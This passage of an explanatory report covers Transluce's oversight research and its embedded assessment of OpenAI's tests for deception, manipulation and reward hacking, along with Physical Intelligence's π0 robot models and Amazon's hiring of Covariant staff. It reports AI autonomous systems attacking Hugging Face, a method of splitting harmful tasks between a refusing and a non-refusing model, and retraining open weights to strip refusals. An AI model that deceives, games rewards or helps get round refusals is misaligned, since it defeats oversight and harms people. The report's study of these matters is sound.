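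That is right in the narrow sense that the output is correct, but the program may not measure what the user had in mind. For example, a model might give shorter, more careful answers when it sees a safety label, and a judge might rate them as less skilful even though the model was not hiding any ability. The plan partly allows for this by letting a person read and run the code, which should at least make mistakes easier to find than in an ordinary chatbot's answer.

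By November 2026, Transluce had published studies of several components of an oversight assistant, including interpreting the internal activity of trillion-parameter models, finding prompts that produce an exact piece of text, and predicting what fine-tuning will do to a model. It had not released a finished assistant, so it is still unknown whether the approach works as a whole.

### The Berkeley group

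Steinhardt's group at Berkeley kept publishing after he founded Transluce. In June 2024, a few months before the launch, Erik Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt released *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They showed that someone can complete a harmful task by splitting it between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that does not, even if neither model would complete the task alone.

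*LatentQA*, by Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Steinhardt, followed in December 2024. It trains a model to answer questions about another model's internal activity, an idea similar to Transluce's later decoders. Kayo Yin and Steinhardt published *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* in early 2025. These papers show that the group stayed active after Transluce launched. They are little evidence of how many new students it has taken on, because the students on them probably began their doctorates before Transluce existed.

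Much of Transluce's early research used open-weight models, so a university group with enough money could have done it. Such a group would have been much less likely to get inside access to OpenAI.

### The assessment inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had made a similar pledge, and the public was worried after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. That month the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, signed by more than 200 people, calling on all frontier AI companies to admit such evaluators. The forum is a network that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

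On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Transluce, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire as assessors. Three days earlier, Transluce had published *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which sets out the terms of its own six-week pilot, starting in early December.

Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses after post-training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one internal to OpenAI, and read their full chains of thought. They can also see selected internal tests and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation. They may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve each participant. OpenAI provides computing power and a workspace but pays no fee.

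Transluce writes the final report and controls its conclusions, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information". That phrase could cover nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company. Transluce may say publicly if the cuts affected its conclusions, and it will list the access requests that OpenAI refused.

It cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. This is a serious restriction, because a company may use its most capable model for months before releasing it. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

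Critics thought the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow scopes and no access to internal Slack messages. Only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who can point out what outsiders miss. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

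OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right about the promise, as Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Its pilot is also modest next to Apollo Research's, which puts six people inside OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). But Mowshowitz rightly points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the partners are credible and nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not agreed the details.

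### Can Transluce stay independent?

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that groups like Transluce are independent. He argues that the same wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund the charities that pay for evaluators, and that staff move between all three. One of his examples is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. He asks how people would react if oil companies had such ties to the groups that inspected them.

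Transluce's policy addresses some of this. The organization refuses money that comes with editorial control, owns no shares in AI developers, and bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a significant financial interest. It also publishes the share of its revenue that comes from AI companies and their employees.

The published share, however, probably understates Transluce's ties to the industry, because it counts only donors who worked for an AI developer when they gave. It leaves out former employees and charities funded by AI investors. Transluce is also assessing OpenAI while receiving far more money from employees of OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic. Readers could see a harsh report as a favour to Anthropic, or a mild one as an attempt to be invited back by OpenAI.

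Access to OpenAI seems a harder problem than funding, since Transluce can replace a donor but only OpenAI can grant access. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but Transluce's own policy classifies the OpenAI Foundation as an AI developer, and nobody outside OpenAI can overrule a refusal.

The o3 test is some evidence that evaluators don't automatically lose access when they criticize a model. Transluce published an embarrassing finding about o3 in 2025, and OpenAI chose Transluce as one of four assessors the next year. This is only one case, and public pressure on OpenAI was unusually strong in the autumn of 2026.

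Transluce can also do plenty of work without anyone's permission. It can search open-weight models for dangerous behaviour, test released models as any customer can, and publish its findings without showing them to a company first. A safety researcher at Google cannot publish findings about Gemini without showing the company first. If OpenAI declined to continue the assessments in 2027, Transluce would no longer see the company's internal tests but could continue most of its research.

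## Sergey Levine, Pieter Abbeel and the robotics companies

Levine and Abbeel both pursued robot foundation models. Such a model is a large model trained on data from many robots and tasks, and it can control robots it was not built for. Chatbots learn from text that is already on the internet, but the internet has few records of robot arms doing tasks such as folding shirts, so someone has to produce them. A company can pay for this on a larger scale than a university group can.

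### Physical Intelligence

Levine's co-founders included Karol Hausman, who came from Google DeepMind and became chief executive, and Chelsea Finn, a Stanford professor whose doctorate Levine and Abbeel had supervised. The company makes models that run on other companies' robots and does not make robots itself.

Physical Intelligence launched in March 2024 with about $70 million and raised about $400 million more that November. Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Physical Intelligence Valued at $5.6 Billion* (2025) reported a further $600 million, in a round led by CapitalG, a growth fund owned by Google's parent company. Another round in 2026 valued the company at $11.5 billion. Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that by October the company was in talks to raise at least $1 billion more at a valuation of about $20 billion.

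The valuation is based on what the models might do later. Skild AI, a competitor that investors valued at $14 billion in January 2026, said in September that its revenue was running at over $100 million a year.

### How π0 works

Physical Intelligence released its first model, π0, in October 2024. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) built it from PaliGemma, an open 3-billion-parameter model already trained on images and text from the internet. They added a network of 300 million parameters, the "action expert", which produces the robot's movements.

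The model receives two or three camera images, a command such as "bag the groceries" and the current angles of the robot's joints. It returns a sequence of 50 actions, which is one second of movement at the model's top speed.

Producing good movements is hard because there is often more than one correct way to move. Suppose a robot has to reach past a cup, and half the people who demonstrated the task went left while the other half went right. A model that learned the average of the demonstrations would hit the cup. Earlier models avoided this problem by turning movements into discrete symbols, much like words, but they struggled with fast and delicate work.

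π0 uses flow matching, which turns random noise into a sequence of actions. Let A be a sequence from a human demonstration, o what the robot observes, and ε random noise of the same size as A.

1. During training, the researchers blend the actions with the noise: A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε. At τ = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the real sequence.
2. The network v sees the blend and the observation, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the real actions. Training minimises the average of ‖v(A^τ, o) − (A − ε)‖².
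3. To act, the model starts from fresh noise and takes ten small steps in the predicted direction: A^(τ+0.1) = A^τ + 0.1 × v(A^τ, o).

(Black and colleagues print the direction as ε − A, but their own rule for the third step needs A − ε. The opposite sign would lead away from the demonstrated actions.)

For example, if a single joint should move by 0.8 and the noise is −0.2, the direction is 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1. Ten steps of 0.1 each then lead from −0.2 to 0.8.

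In practice the network isn't given the right answer, so its first steps move toward a compromise between the plausible ones. As the noise shrinks, it becomes clear which answer the blend is closer to. With the cup, noise that starts slightly to the left or right becomes a movement to that side, not one down the middle.

Flow matching is a variant of diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. The papers Black and colleagues cite for diffusion include one from 2020 by Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Abbeel, so Levine's company built its first model partly on an idea from Abbeel's Berkeley group.

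### What π0 could do

The training data included about 10,000 hours of demonstrations on seven kinds of robot and 68 tasks, plus public datasets from other laboratories. Tasks are defined broadly, so clearing a table counts as one task whatever is on it.

Training had two stages. The first used all the data, including clumsy demonstrations. The second used a smaller set of good demonstrations of one task, from five hours for the simplest tasks to more than 100 for the hardest. The clumsy demonstrations are useful because people who perform a task well rarely make mistakes, so a model trained only on good demonstrations gets few examples of how to recover from mistakes.

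After the first stage alone, π0 beat two earlier open models, OpenVLA and Octo, on all five test tasks. It was nearly perfect at folding shirts and at the easier version of clearing a table. After the second stage, it could handle jobs that take 5 to 20 minutes, such as folding a bin of crumpled laundry, and it earned more than half the available points on each of them.

The comparison with OpenVLA and Octo is less impressive than it looks because Black and colleagues did not have time to train them for as long as π0, and OpenVLA was not designed for this kind of data. However, a version of π0 with less training still beat both.

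A fairer test compared π0 with methods that learn one task from scratch. At putting a plastic container in a microwave, π0 did about as well as these methods after five hours of demonstrations, but clearly better after one hour. Pre-training seems to help most when there is little data for the task, as would be the case for a new customer.

Each score is an average over only ten trials, so a robot that succeeds in eight of them could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%. Ten trials are enough to distinguish a good model from a very bad one, but not to determine whether a robot is reliable enough to use in a kitchen.

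### From π0 to π0.7

Later models addressed different weaknesses. π0.5, from April 2025, could clean kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. π*0.6, from November 2025, used reinforcement learning to become faster and more reliable at particular tasks. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) then combined much of this in a single model with about 5 billion parameters.

Their main idea is to tell the model how good each piece of training data is. People score the quality of each recorded attempt from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes, and the label also includes how long the attempt took. The model can then learn from failures without copying them. To use the trained model, the user asks for a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes.

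Ai and colleagues tested this by training eight models to fold laundry, four with the labels and four without. In each group, one model learned from the best 30% of the data, one from the best 50%, one from the best 80% and one from all of it. Adding lower-quality data always improved the models trained with labels but could make the others worse.

π0.7 can also use a picture of what the scene should look like a few moments later, which a separate image model draws. And a person can coach it through an unfamiliar job in words. Asked simply to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, the robot would fail, but it could follow a series of instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained a second model to give these instructions, so that the robot could do the whole job alone.

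In one experiment, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms that had never been used to collect laundry data. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert human operators who had also never folded a shirt with those arms. The operators would presumably improve with practice, so this compares first attempts rather than the best each can do.

Success rates are often above 90% for familiar tasks, but between 60% and 80% for unfamiliar tasks or familiar tasks on an unfamiliar robot. Ai and colleagues also admit that they cannot be sure which tasks are really new, because the dataset is so large that it may contain something similar under another name.

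### Which models are open

In February 2025, Physical Intelligence released the weights and code for π0 and π0-FAST, a variant that generates actions as a series of tokens. It later added π0.5. A university group can download these models and adapt them to its own robots without first collecting 10,000 hours of data.

The company offers its latest models on different terms. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced in October that outside developers could upload data, adapt a model on the company's computers and then run it over the internet. One early user, Almond, spent four days getting a robot to smooth the edges of parts for its own assembly. Some users had network problems, which are more serious for a robot than for a chatbot.

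This is a sensible way to find customers, but it gives researchers less, since they cannot look inside a model they rent.

### Covariant and the Amazon deal

Abbeel had founded Covariant in 2017 with three former students, Peter Chen, Rocky Duan and Tianhao Zhang. Its robots picked goods out of bins in paying customers' warehouses, so the company could collect data there instead of hiring people to produce all of it.

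In March 2024, the month that Physical Intelligence launched, Covariant announced a robot foundation model called RFM-1. Covariant trained the 8-billion-parameter model on text, images, video, robot actions and sensor readings. The model turns these into tokens and predicts the next one, as a language model does with words. Because it also predicts video, it can generate a short clip of what is likely to happen if the robot grasps an object in a certain way, and the robot can use such clips to choose between grasps. Covariant built RFM-1 around warehouse work, a much narrower field than the household chores Levine's company took on.

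In a typical licence-and-hire deal on August 30, 2024, Amazon hired Abbeel, Chen, Duan and about a quarter of Covariant's staff, and took a non-exclusive licence to the company's models. Covariant continued under new management.

The Washington Post reported that a whistleblower later complained to US authorities that the deal was an acquisition in disguise. According to the complaint, the price was $380 million. In 2024, companies generally had to notify the government of an acquisition worth more than $119.5 million and wait for a review before completing it.

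Whatever the price, the notification rules apply only when a company acquires shares or assets. Hiring people does not count as either, and US regulators do not normally treat a non-exclusive licence as the purchase of an asset. The whistleblower's case is strongest if Covariant could not realistically compete, or license its models to anyone else, after the deal. If it could, Amazon has a good argument that it bought only what the contract says.

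The threshold also determines only whether a company must notify the government in advance. Regulators can still challenge a deal that fell outside the notification rules, and they have shown some interest in deals like these. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission inquired about Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's earlier deal with Adept, both AI startups. Andrew Ferguson, its chairman, said in January 2026 that the agency would look at whether companies were using such deals to avoid merger review, which is still far from suing anyone.

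### Abbeel's work at Amazon

Amazon hired Abbeel for robotics but soon gave him a wider job. In December 2024 it announced a laboratory in San Francisco for research on artificial general intelligence. David Luan, a co-founder of Adept, was its head, and Abbeel was one of its senior researchers. The lab worked on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer or in the physical world. Amazon closed the lab in July 2026.

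In December 2025 Amazon put Abbeel, a professor known for robot learning, in charge of its research on frontier models. He also continued to work with the company's robotics teams.

On December 1, 2026, his group released Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon presents as an American alternative to Chinese ones. According to "Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights" (The Rundown AI, December 2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost. If the cost is per attempt, Ergo is nearly eight times cheaper per task solved. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

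### Safety research at the two companies

Neither company is a safety venture. Black and colleagues measured how well π0 completed its tasks, and their main experiments included no safety tests. The experiments on π0.7 likewise measured the model's dexterity, how well it followed instructions, and how well it performed on new robots and tasks.

One of the experiments is close to alignment research. In the training data, robots that cleared tables always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues told the robot to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. Earlier models tended to ignore the instruction and repeat the pattern from the training data, while π0.7 was much better at following it. This is useful because a robot that ignores its user is hard to correct. But a robot that follows such instructions may also follow ones it should refuse, and the experiment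 did not test this.

Physical Intelligence's customers are moving beyond laundry to work where mistakes can do more harm. One partner, Actor, has used the company's models to run a wheel loader, which can kill someone, with nobody in the cab at a commercial site in Utah.

Amazon, which sells general AI models, does more formal testing. Its Frontier Model Safety Framework, from February 2025, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities related to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Amazon tested its Nova Premier model against these thresholds that year and judged it safe to release. The framework resembles Google's and has the same weakness, because the company assesses its own models.

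Testing before release matters more for a model like Ergo than for one that stays on Amazon's servers. Amazon can monitor and withdraw a hosted model, but it cannot recall downloaded weights, which people can retrain to remove the model's refusals.

Abbeel co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game" in 2016. He now has more influence over how a large company trains its models than almost any academic safety researcher, but safety is only one part of his job, which is to make the models better.

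### Berkeley ties, access and publication

Both men kept their professorships. Levine may do his company work within the university's allowance for outside work, or he may be on partial leave. Leading frontier model research at Amazon surely takes more time than that allowance permits, so Abbeel is probably on at least partial leave.

Their groups kept publishing. In October 2024, two months after the Amazon deal, Kevin Frans, Danijar Hafner, Levine and Abbeel released *One Step Diffusion via Shortcut Models*, which trains a model to generate output in one step instead of the many steps used in diffusion and flow matching. Levine also worked with Dragan on the 2025 paper about agents that empower the people they assist. Some of this work probably began before the moves, as with Dragan's and Steinhardt's groups.

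Levine's company and his research group overlap. Kevin Black, the first author of the π0 paper, was one of his doctoral students. The overlap gives students access to far more robots than Berkeley has, but it can also draw them away from problems of no use to the company.

The additional resources are mostly people and machines. The ten operators in the shirt-folding experiment were all among the most experienced 2%, which implies a pool of at least 500 people who have operated the robots. No professor could pay that many people out of research grants. Abbeel gained the computing power to train general models, as well as access to Amazon's warehouses.

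Physical Intelligence decides what Levine may publish about its models. So far it has published detailed papers and released three sets of open weights, but it is looking for its first revenue, which gives it more reason to keep its best methods to itself. Amazon, a much larger company, makes that decision for its own models. It released Ergo's weights, so outsiders can test that model without permission, but they depend on Amazon for any account of how it was trained.
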